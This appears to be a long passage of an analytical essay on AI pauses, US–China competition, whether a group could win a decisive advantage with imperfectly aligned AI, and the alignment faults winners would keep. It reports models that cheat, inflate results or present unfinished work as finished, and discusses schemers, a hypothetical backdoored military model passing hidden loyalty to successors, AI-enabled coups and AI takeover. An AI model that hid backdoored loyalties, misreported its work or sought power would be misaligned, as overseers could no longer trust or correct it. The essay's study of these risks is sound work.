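Belrose's third worry was that work would move to less careful people. Illegal laboratories might rent chips abroad, and the researchers least worried about safety might go to work for countries that had not joined the pause. Scher and colleagues agree that a partial halt would fail this way, and they propose worldwide enforcement. Belrose thinks an authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause could lead to permanent tyranny.

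Scher and colleagues reply that the danger of tyranny is greater without an agreement, since perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. Carlsmith takes both dangers seriously. Carlsmith's greatest concern about pauses is that they could concentrate power, particularly if one country enforces a pause through military dominance. Carlsmith also thinks some advocates of pauses have been too slow to admit that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. The objections about cheating and concentrated power are hard to answer together, because tightening enforcement to reduce cheating also concentrates more power.

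Bostrom, whose model favours a short pause late in development, ends with a list of ways a pause could go badly:

- If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered.
- An exemption for national security could move AI work into secret military programmes.
- Regulators might create a great deal of paperwork without making anything safer.
- A temporary halt could harden into a permanent ban.

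Bostrom looks most favourably on a pause in which the leader uses up its own lead, because it ends by itself when a rival catches up. He also describes a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. This deal would avoid many of the mechanisms in the MIRI draft, but it would work better for faults that researchers can fix quickly than for those that take decades to understand.

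Scher and colleagues would answer that waiting is also risky. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so people who wait for the ideal moment to stop may miss it. Chips also spread to more places every year, and governments that come to see AI as a military asset may start building secret facilities. Scher and colleagues think stopping too early is safer than finding that an agreement can no longer be enforced.

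### Where proposals stood in late 2026

In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay days after an employee quit over safety. Amodei wanted independent auditors and international rules, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that development should slow. Amodei also warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

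They were asking for a slowdown rather than a halt, and Amodei wrote that progress would "still seem fast". Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, identified obstacles even to a slowdown, including competition with China, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump. The companies' proposals depended on their rivals joining in and partly on regulation.

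The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about superintelligence. At a summit in late September, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By mid-November, the two countries were developing a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents with their most advanced models, and planned to exchange methods for testing those models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

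None of these steps limits training or lets inspectors into a data centre, but they resemble the start of the gradual route that Scher and colleagues recommend, in which countries build confidence by sharing information before they accept limits. Arms control has often worked this way, but slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991. If AI matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, as Patel expects, governments will have to move several times faster to agree on a pause in time.

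## Can a human group win a decisive advantage with imperfectly aligned AI?

A group that could dominate its rivals would not need their agreement to a pause, but it would first have to gain that advantage, probably using AI whose alignment flaws had not yet been fixed.

### How a small lead might grow

A lead in AI could widen, because better AI helps people build better AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, the developer would get through a decade of AI development in a year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that rivals might find it practically impossible to catch up while such growth continued.

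Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one group could dominate even in the more gradual takeoff many people expect, where several developers are close together and the weaker ones can unite against the leader. During and after the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology was plausibly enough to overpower a rival. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and leads of that size are fairly common.

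Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that this argument wrongly equates a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 secret discoveries and its rival makes 100 a year, so the rival is three years behind. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rival makes 1,000 discoveries a year and can catch up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secrets.

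Faster progress therefore shrinks both the lead a group needs and the lead it has. Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread. A single company might still gain one if it did about 30% of the important research when the acceleration began. Kokotajlo pictured such a company gaining control of its own government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than fighting it.

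### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the observation that large and small economies can now grow at the same rate for decades, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster. In Forethought's simple model, an economy that starts with output *Y*₀ has, after *t* years, an output of

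*Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

where *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* × *Y*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table applies the formula to two economies with invented sizes of 60 and 40, which at first grow by 6% and 4% a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
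| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula gives infinite output before year 17, so real growth would have to level off, but by then the smaller economy might hardly matter.

Trade among other countries makes it harder for the leader to pull away. If they trade freely with one another, they grow like a single large economy, so the leader needs more than half of the world's output. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought estimates that a rise like Britain's in the Industrial Revolution would raise that share to about 70%, and that the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

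Copying is a bigger obstacle, because the leader has to invent each technology, while others can buy a robot and take it apart. AI would also be most valuable in combination with factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States. If American AI taught German workers to build better robots, for example, those robots would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected this to become easier once AI did the research, because no human researchers would be left to leak secrets or spy for a rival.

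Near-term alignment failures would have plenty of time to do harm on this route, because the country would have to depend on AI throughout its economy for years before it won a decisive advantage.

### Defeating a nuclear deterrent

A military breakthrough could be quicker. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in most conflicts, perhaps by wrecking their power grids with a cyberweapon, but its rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent that retaliation, perhaps by finding every hidden submarine and mobile launcher or by building an impenetrable missile defence.

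Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive advantage against a nuclear power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that rivals could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues think humans may be unable to predict this, and compare people who speculate about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

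A small error could ruin the attempt. Suppose a rival has 20 missile submarines and an AI system has a 95% chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the system has only a 36% chance of finding all 20. At 99% each, the chance rises to 82%, which leaves nearly a one in five chance that at least one survives to retaliate. A system that presents unfinished work as finished might report that it had found them all. An attack based on that report could start a nuclear war, even if no AI was seeking power.

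### How far ahead is the United States?

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which left some countries far richer than others, and says the administration wants American AI dominance, partly through technology exports. Exporting the technology is in tension with Forethought's analysis, in which a country that wants to outgrow the rest has to keep its technology to itself.

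By most public measures, China was catching up for much of 2026. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, the state-run newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But these percentages compare test scores and don't measure how far behind China is in time. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

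One reason is access to chips. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which let them avoid American limits on chip exports to China. Since 19 November, American rules have required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide Chinese companies with a lot of computing power, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If the Chinese developer Moonshot loses this access completely, it expects to need a year or more between major models, twice as long as now, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

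The other reason is a dispute over distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is a common technique, and Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as one. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

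If the official is right, the United States could widen its lead considerably by preventing distillation. If the other two are right, China has strengths that preventing distillation would not affect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* estimates that 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) points out that China also has dozens of strong developers, while the United States has three at the frontier. Those three compete with one another, so the American lead does not belong to any one group.

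The United States is therefore ahead, but nowhere near a decisive advantage. A nine-month lead is within Kokotajlo's original range of four months to three years, but the United States would have to keep that lead while everyone's research accelerated.

### Too weak to win or too strong to trust

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that nobody can win safely with imperfectly aligned AI. In his view, any AI strong enough to stop other people from building dangerous AI is also strong enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned.

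Yudkowsky's example of a sufficiently powerful act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. Yudkowsky doesn't recommend this and only uses it to show roughly how much power the task would take. In the version of the essay that MIRI later published, Yudkowsky says that building a sponge is very safe but does not stop a careless rival from destroying the world six months later. If a weak system could solve this problem, people could probably solve it today without AI. They can't, because the developers they would have to stop are about as capable as they are and don't want to stop.

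The dilemma depends on which of two capability levels AI reaches first. Let U be the lowest level at which AI could give its owners a decisive advantage, and D the lowest level at which a misaligned system could take power from them. The owners can win safely with imperfect AI only if U is below D. Yudkowsky thinks U is above D. In that case gradual progress does not help, because AI would spend longer at levels where it was dangerous but could not yet give its owners a decisive advantage.

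Yudkowsky's argument about weak AI is not conclusive, because AI that is no cleverer than people could still do things they can't if it is cheap and runs in many copies. A million AI programmers working around the clock, for example, could repair software that nobody has had time to fix. But rivals would have AI workers too, so a group would need many more than its rivals, or much better ones, to dominate.

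The argument about strong AI depends partly on how the AI is misaligned, since fitness-seekers should stay controllable at higher capability levels than schemers. But the owners' control would still weaken as the AI became more capable. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that people remain better off with AI only if it is sufficiently aligned or if they have leverage over it. They have leverage when the AI needs something they supply, or when they can penalize it for breaking a bargain. Both kinds of leverage fade as AI becomes more capable, and defeating a foreign rival would not restore them, so alignment becomes the only protection.

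### Is AI useful before it is dangerous?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano agrees with much of *AGI Ruin*, including the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he argues that they can learn a great deal from experiments before that try, and that AI will probably become very useful before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He expects AI systems to suggest ideas and find problems in them long before they can double the pace of AI research. Systems that can double that pace should also be able to speed up alignment research a lot.

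The evidence from 2026 favours Christiano on this point. Claude was leading a sizeable share of Anthropic's research while METR still attributed the low risk from the company's models mainly to their weakness. So AI became useful to researchers while it was below D. It was also far below U, since nobody has come close to using it to dominate the world.

Christiano also thinks that checking research is much easier than doing it, which would let people use AI's work safely. That held in Epoch's experiment on training methods, where people caught the models' inflated results, but it is more doubtful for conceptual alignment research.

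Christiano's larger objection is to the idea of a pivotal act. A company with enough power to shut down every other AI project could also impose any world order it liked, so governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly governments would respond and how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret.

Christiano thinks aligned AI can reduce the danger without any single decisive act. It can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up opportunities that a rogue system might otherwise exploit to grow. This may well be a good way to make the world safer, but it does not support seeking a decisive advantage, because it reduces the need for any group to have one.

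### Ways to escape the dilemma

Someone who still wanted to win could try to lower U, the level of AI needed for a decisive advantage, or raise D, the level at which its faults become fatal.

One way to lower U is to use many copies of a modest system, none of which needs to be brilliant. Christiano expects early AI to carry out impressive projects this way. Developers would train it on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects that people gradually automate. But 10,000 fast copies doing world-class research would together be a powerful system. They could also spread a bad goal among themselves, as Mallen fears, so adding copies may lower D as well as U.

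A group might also gain an advantage from specialised AI. A chess program can beat any human and threatens no one, and a submarine detector might be similarly harmless to its owners yet still change the balance of power. Yudkowsky doubts that developers can keep powerful abilities this narrow, and compares the idea to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. His doubt seems right for AI that invents new weapons, which needs a broad understanding of the world, but less convincing for a detector. However, a detector alone would not be enough against a rival with land-based missiles, and its owners would still have to trust it not to miss any submarines.

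A developer could instead try to raise D by building AI that accepts correction. If a strong system always let people switch it off and retrain it, they could fix its faults as they appeared. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* points out that Yudkowsky's examples of pivotal acts assume AI of this kind. MIRI tried and failed to find a precise mathematical description of it. Christiano considers this weak evidence that it is impossible, because few people have worked on the problem.

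AI that accepts correction seems to be the most direct way to deal with imperfect alignment, but it works only if people notice a fault before it does irreversible harm. For example, a country can't undo a surprise attack it launched because of a flawed report.

### Sharing the work among many groups

Human institutions could also do most of the work and use AI only for parts of it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that humanity needs to change course but thinks it is dangerous for one group to try this alone. A laboratory that planned to burn the world's GPUs would frighten its rivals into rushing. It would also have to hire people willing to break laws and cross borders for the greater good, and its leaders might reasonably worry about what those people would do next.

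Critch proposes that many states and companies each carry out part of the change. As a simplified example, they might make the internet far more secure and install devices that could use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any computers running rogue AI. One company might design the devices while governments decide where to put them.

Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. Another commenter compared the devices to missiles and asked what would happen if the system wrongly detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. A third said that people could not do that much monitoring themselves, and that any software complex enough to do it could probably be hacked.

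These are good objections to Critch's example, but weaker ones to the general idea. When several institutions share a job, each can check the others' work, and a fault in one company's AI need not affect the whole. The institutions can also start with systems too weak to give anyone a decisive advantage. But they have to cooperate, so this approach faces many of the same political difficulties as a pause.

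### What would rivals do?

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project would be self-defeating. They argue that satellites could easily spot it and that many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens. They also argue that China would not wait for the outcome, because its survival would be threatened whether the United States came to dominate it or lost control of the AI.

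Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage one another's most threatening projects, and call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A country might start by spying, then secretly corrupt its rival's training data. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, fire missiles at the building, or threaten something else its rival valued. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long, and the centre would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

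If every country expects this response, perhaps none will try to dominate. The result would resemble a pause without a formal agreement, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a temporary standoff during which countries could agree on inspections. The standoff could also make alignment harder. Training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, so developers might struggle to tell whether a strange fault came from their own methods or from an enemy's sabotage.

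Rendall and colleagues are less sure that countries would go through with the threat. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, especially if its leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

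Two of the same researchers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that deterrence would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would make dangerous projects harder to find and stop. They add that deterrence could escalate into war, but so could an unrestrained race. They still see a benefit in deterrence, since it would give researchers more time to solve technical problems.

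To win a decisive advantage, a national project would have to survive sabotage, stay ahead, keep control of its AI, and turn that AI into something that defeats a nuclear deterrent. If it had a 70% chance at each step (an invented number), assuming success at the previous steps, it would have only a 24% chance of succeeding at all four. Working faster might improve its chance of staying ahead, but would probably reduce its chance of keeping control.

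An open American bid for dominance could push China into a race for superintelligence that it may not yet have joined. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes the United States and China as racing to build more powerful models, but Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem to be racing for superintelligence in particular, and that most of the talk of such a race comes from the United States.

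### How racing uses up the time for repair

Supporters of racing often say that a lead would give the leader time to work on safety. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that a country comfortably ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to work on alignment during an intelligence explosion, then negotiate a safety agreement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would give in and would not attack first. It also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

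The lead might also buy less repair than its length suggests. Suppose the rival is *L* months behind at today's pace. If research on capabilities then becomes *s* times faster for both countries, and safety research becomes *r* times faster, the leader can do the following amount of safety work, measured in months at today's pace, before the rival catches up:

safety work = *L* × *r* / *s*

If AI makes both capabilities and safety research ten times faster, a nine-month lead shrinks to less than a month on the calendar, but the leader can still do nine months' worth of safety work in that time. If AI makes safety research only twice as fast, because the results are harder to check, the leader can do less than two months' worth. It can do even less if it keeps part of its lead in order to win.

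Racing also diverts money and researchers from safety, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on alignment. Fear of losing may make leaders take bigger risks. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first nuclear test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. In a race for superintelligence, officials might accept a risk of more than 10% if they thought they would otherwise lose.

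Countries could share what they learn about alignment even while they compete, because none of them benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think that methods for aligning AI could spread in the same way. A country that shared them would reduce the danger from its rivals' systems as well as its own, whichever country was ahead.

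## What alignment problems would the winners still have?

Even if one country wins a decisive advantage and its AI makes no fatal mistake along the way, the systems that planned the campaign and now run the army would still have the faults they had before. Premise 5 is that whatever comes next does not inherit those faults. Whether that is true depends on what the winners do with the systems that keep them in power.

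### The hopeful case

A winner would have nobody to race against, so it could take precautions that a developer with a rival three months behind can't. It could halt development everywhere without negotiating a treaty, retire any model it distrusted, and have people repeat the most important safety research by hand. It could spend thirty years on this and build superintelligence only once the evidence was good.

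Winning might also provide evidence about whether the AI is aligned. Developers can't safely give a system a real chance to seize power to see what it does, but a winner would have run that test by accident. In a discussion of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), one reader thought that if AI took over a country on somebody's orders and then handed that person the power, this would suggest that alignment was working.

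If an AI system handed over the country, that would be fairly good evidence that it didn't want power immediately. It would be weaker evidence that the system wasn't a schemer expecting a better chance later, or a fitness-seeker expecting a high score for handing the country over.

A winner could fix its AI, as the hopeful case shows, but it would also have to want to and be able to tell when it had succeeded.

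### Loyalty that nobody can check

Even dictators have needed supporters, who can desert them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that a ruler with completely loyal AI soldiers and officials would be free of this restraint. Fewer people would also be able to notice the AI going wrong and stop it.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power. A leader could replace staff with AI that obeys only that leader. A few people could have sole access to AI that is extremely good at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Or someone could secretly train a system to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone.

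Suppose an engineer trains a model to behave normally until it controls weapons, and then to put the engineer's orders first. Ordinary tests would miss this because they would not put the model in charge of weapons. If the model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and eventually every system running the army might have it. A committee of ten could win a decisive advantage believing that the AI served the committee, and learn otherwise only when one member ordered it to act against the rest.

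This AI is perfectly aligned with the engineer, but to everyone else it is much like a schemer and just as hard to detect.

The reader who saw a successful coup as a good sign for alignment also thought attempting one would be seriously dangerous. People who use AI to seize power have to trust it and can't easily have others supervise it, so a coup attempt could make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. This danger is greatest when there are only a handful of plotters. A government that won openly could keep thousands of people watching its AI, though each of them might also threaten its leaders.

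### Reasons to hurry

Even with no rival, a winner might want superintelligence quickly, for example because its leaders were old or ill. Bostrom's model gives a rough idea of the effect. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years for people with 40 years left to live. A leader with only ten years left, who cared about nothing except living longer, would wait about four months and launch with the risk still at 48%.

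Leaders might also doubt that their advantage would last. Secrets leak, better algorithms reduce the number of chips a hidden project needs, and ambitious colleagues may be waiting for a chance to replace them. A president who expected to lose the next election might want to finish building superintelligence before leaving office.

However, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that societies tend to spend more on safety as they get richer, partly because people with comfortable lives will pay more to avoid dying. If weaker AI had already made the winners rich and slowed their ageing, they would have good reasons to be patient.

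### Fewer people to find the faults

Outsiders such as METR, AISI and Gray Swan found many of the faults known in 2026. A dominant group could turn them away, and if it had shut down every other developer, nobody could compare its models with another company's.

Losing independent reviewers could greatly reduce the chance of finding faults, even if the remaining reviewers were competent. Suppose five independent teams each have a 30% chance of finding a hidden fault. The chance that at least one finds it is 83%. These numbers are invented, and the benefit of having five teams would be smaller in practice because real teams would tend to miss the same things. But a winner that merged all five into one obedient department would still lose much of that benefit.

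Critics inside the government could disappear too. Politicians already choose advisers partly for their loyalty and ideology, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI advisers could also flatter their users. In *AI 2027*, four committee members voted against continuing to use the suspect system, but a single ruler might never hear arguments like theirs.

A sensible winner could pay independent critics and protect them from punishment. It would then have to tolerate public warnings that its army was unsafe, which governments with far less to lose often find difficult.

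### Why superintelligence might not put things right

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would eventually help people remove a bad winner and restore a fair balance of power. AI needs less ability to help people who already have money, offices and soldiers seize power than to seize it from everyone by itself. Humans might therefore seize power with AI of intermediate ability before any AI could do so alone. A later superintelligence might be able to work out how to undo the takeover, but the people who had seized power would control it and would not want to use it for that.

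Sharing power is also easier to arrange before anybody has won. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having them all. They could agree in advance that the winner would share the benefits and respect the loser's sovereignty. After winning, a country would no longer have a reason to make such a deal, and it would keep an earlier promise only if something compelled it to or if its leaders were unusually honourable.

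The result could be lock-in, a state in which a distribution of power or a set of values becomes practically impossible to change. AI surveillance and lie detection could help a regime find its opponents. Leaders might one day alter their own minds, or their children's, so that their beliefs could not change. A world government would have no competitors to outlast it or set a better example.

AI could be the most durable part of such a regime. Human supporters change their minds and die, but a regime could save a copy of a loyal model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. If the saved model had an undiscovered fault, every new copy would have it too.

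This conflicts with the hopeful case. The winners must be able to change their AI in order to repair it, but they must also stop people from changing it if they want it to stay loyal. Stronger safeguards against disloyal engineers may therefore make it harder for honest ones to correct mistakes.

Lock-in can sometimes be good. MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss AI that could make treaties binding, for instance if each country's automated army were built to be unable to break the agreement. The same technology could bind a winner to share power, but only if people installed it before the victory. It could also make a badly drafted treaty last as long as a good one.

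### Surviving and having a good future

Even if near-term alignment failures stopped threatening human survival, the future might not be good. Misaligned AI could also conceivably take power and treat people fairly well, though this is hardly something to rely on.

| What happens after the victory | Do people lose control to AI? | Is the future good? |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's AI turns on it and kills everyone | Yes | No |
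| The winner repairs its AI and uses it to oppress people | No | No |
| The winner repairs its AI and shares power widely | No | Probably |
| Misaligned AI takes power but treats people well | Yes | Perhaps, although people no longer decide |

The five-premise argument is about the first question in the table. People who hope one country will win usually also want a good answer to the second.

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues that a human victory might even be the worse result, because he expects future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. He says that current models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people, and that people often profit from behaving badly. Developers can also choose what an AI learns from, whereas evolution and experience have taught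 people to be quite selfish. But Davidson adds that future models may be less nice, because more of their training will reward economically useful work and less will reward good character.

Davidson also considers what a takeover would reveal about whoever carried it out. If AI took over, alignment would presumably have failed, and the AI might have values completely alien to people. A human who took over would probably have the "dark triad" of traits: narcissism, psychopathy and a willingness to manipulate others.

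A participant in the discussion of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* also expected AI to have better values on average, but was much less certain about AI's values than about people's. That uncertainty could make an AI takeover worse than a human one. Suppose we score values on an invented scale where higher is better, and the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 for people and 1 for AI. If the standard deviation is 1 for people and 3 for AI, the worst 5% of people average about −2.1 and the worst 5% of AI systems average about −5.2. If only the worst 5% of each group would seize power, an AI that did so would on average have much worse values than a person who did, even though AI has better values overall.

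Another participant, who had discussed the question with colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk, recalled that several of them thought a human takeover was probably better in expectation. Their view seems the safer guess, because Davidson's comparison relies on how models behave now, and they may only appear aligned. The systems that cheated in 2026 were also polite and patient. But Davidson gives a good reason not to treat a human victory as safe in itself, which is that the contest would select for people who want absolute power.

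### Would it be better to pause before anyone wins?

In *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, Michael Dickens (2026) argues that AI could ruin the future even if developers had solved alignment, for example through coups, mass unemployment, the mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, or permanent moral mistakes. Solving one of these "post-alignment problems" would not remove the rest, whereas a global pause would give people more time to work on all of them.

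Dickens argues that aligned superintelligence can't simply solve these problems for us. If its values are fixed, people must get the moral questions right before they build it. If it is corrigible, meaning it obeys its owners and lets them change its goals, the first people to control it could take over the world. Giving everyone access would avoid that but also arm people who want to do harm.

One reader replied that most of these problems reduce to a struggle over who controls the AI. The reader expected AI that acts independently on somebody's behalf to soon replace corrigible AI, because a system that has to check with its owner would lose to one that doesn't. If the independent AI shared a person's values, it would deal with unemployment, animal suffering or misuse as that person would want after careful reflection. The remaining task would be to make sure the right people were involved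 before anyone switched it on.

Dickens accepted that a good person with absolute power would solve all the problems at once, and admitted to having missed this. But Dickens saw "basically zero chance" that good people would win a struggle for that power, because the most power-hungry people would win it. The outcome might be better than extinction, or worse if the winners were vindictive enough to torture their enemies. The reader did not claim that the struggle would be easy to win, compared it to getting a particular person elected president with far higher stakes, and was sympathetic to pausing because it would be so hard.

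"Basically zero" seems too strong, since people who do not crave power sometimes get it through elections or by accident. But Dickens's point about selection is sound, and Davidson makes a similar one. The reader's argument about corrigible AI is also weaker when one group dominates, because the winner has no rival whose AI acts faster and could make its own AI wait for permission without falling behind.

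Another participant proposed a middle way, in which a superintelligence could refuse to help anyone grab power but accept changes to its values through a legitimate process that required many groups to agree. Dickens answered that this would still fix at least one value permanently, and that nobody knows how to specify such a value safely. A small mistake in it might lock the world into a poor future. The participant thought the proposal could work without a pause, but still wanted development to pause or slow down considerably.

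A group that had already won would have to give up some of its own power to build such a system, so the proposal is much more promising if several countries adopt it together during a pause than if it depends on a victor's generosity. Dickens was not certain that campaigning for a pause was the best use of effort, but thought a pause would be easier to achieve than quickly solving every post-alignment problem.

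### Handing decisions to AI

Even a well-meaning winner with obedient AI could gradually lose control of it. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, compared this to the history of monarchy in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Kings once owned everything and had absolute power, but many of their successors became figureheads.

A winner might lose control to its AI gradually, as some kings did to their ministers, through a series of reasonable decisions. It might hand over the power grid, then the budget, then the police, because the AI would manage each better than people could. The winner could still overrule the AI, but would understand less and less about the consequences. A winner that kept its AI correctable would have a better chance than those kings, who could not retrain their ministers, at least while it still understood what needed correcting.

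In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand over decisions to AI at all. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems. The argument, similar to the one for self-driving cars, is that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, people who insist on deciding for themselves will cause deaths that AI would have prevented.

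Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would really want to "turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But Amodei also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

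Rival executives objected to a handover, though they did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the day the Axios report appeared. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He opposes AI governing society, but thinks it is often desirable for AI to complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thought it might be right to slow or stop some uses of AI, including building its successors without enough human supervision. According to Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI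 and free will* (2026), he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thought it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writings and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) and found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements.

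Amodei's distinction makes sense for a single task but is less clear when many tasks add up. A government could ask AI to draft a budget, then to choose which hospitals to close, then to answer the people who complained. AI could complete each of these tasks from beginning to end, and together they make up much of governing, so a winner could hand over a country to AI without ever deciding to.

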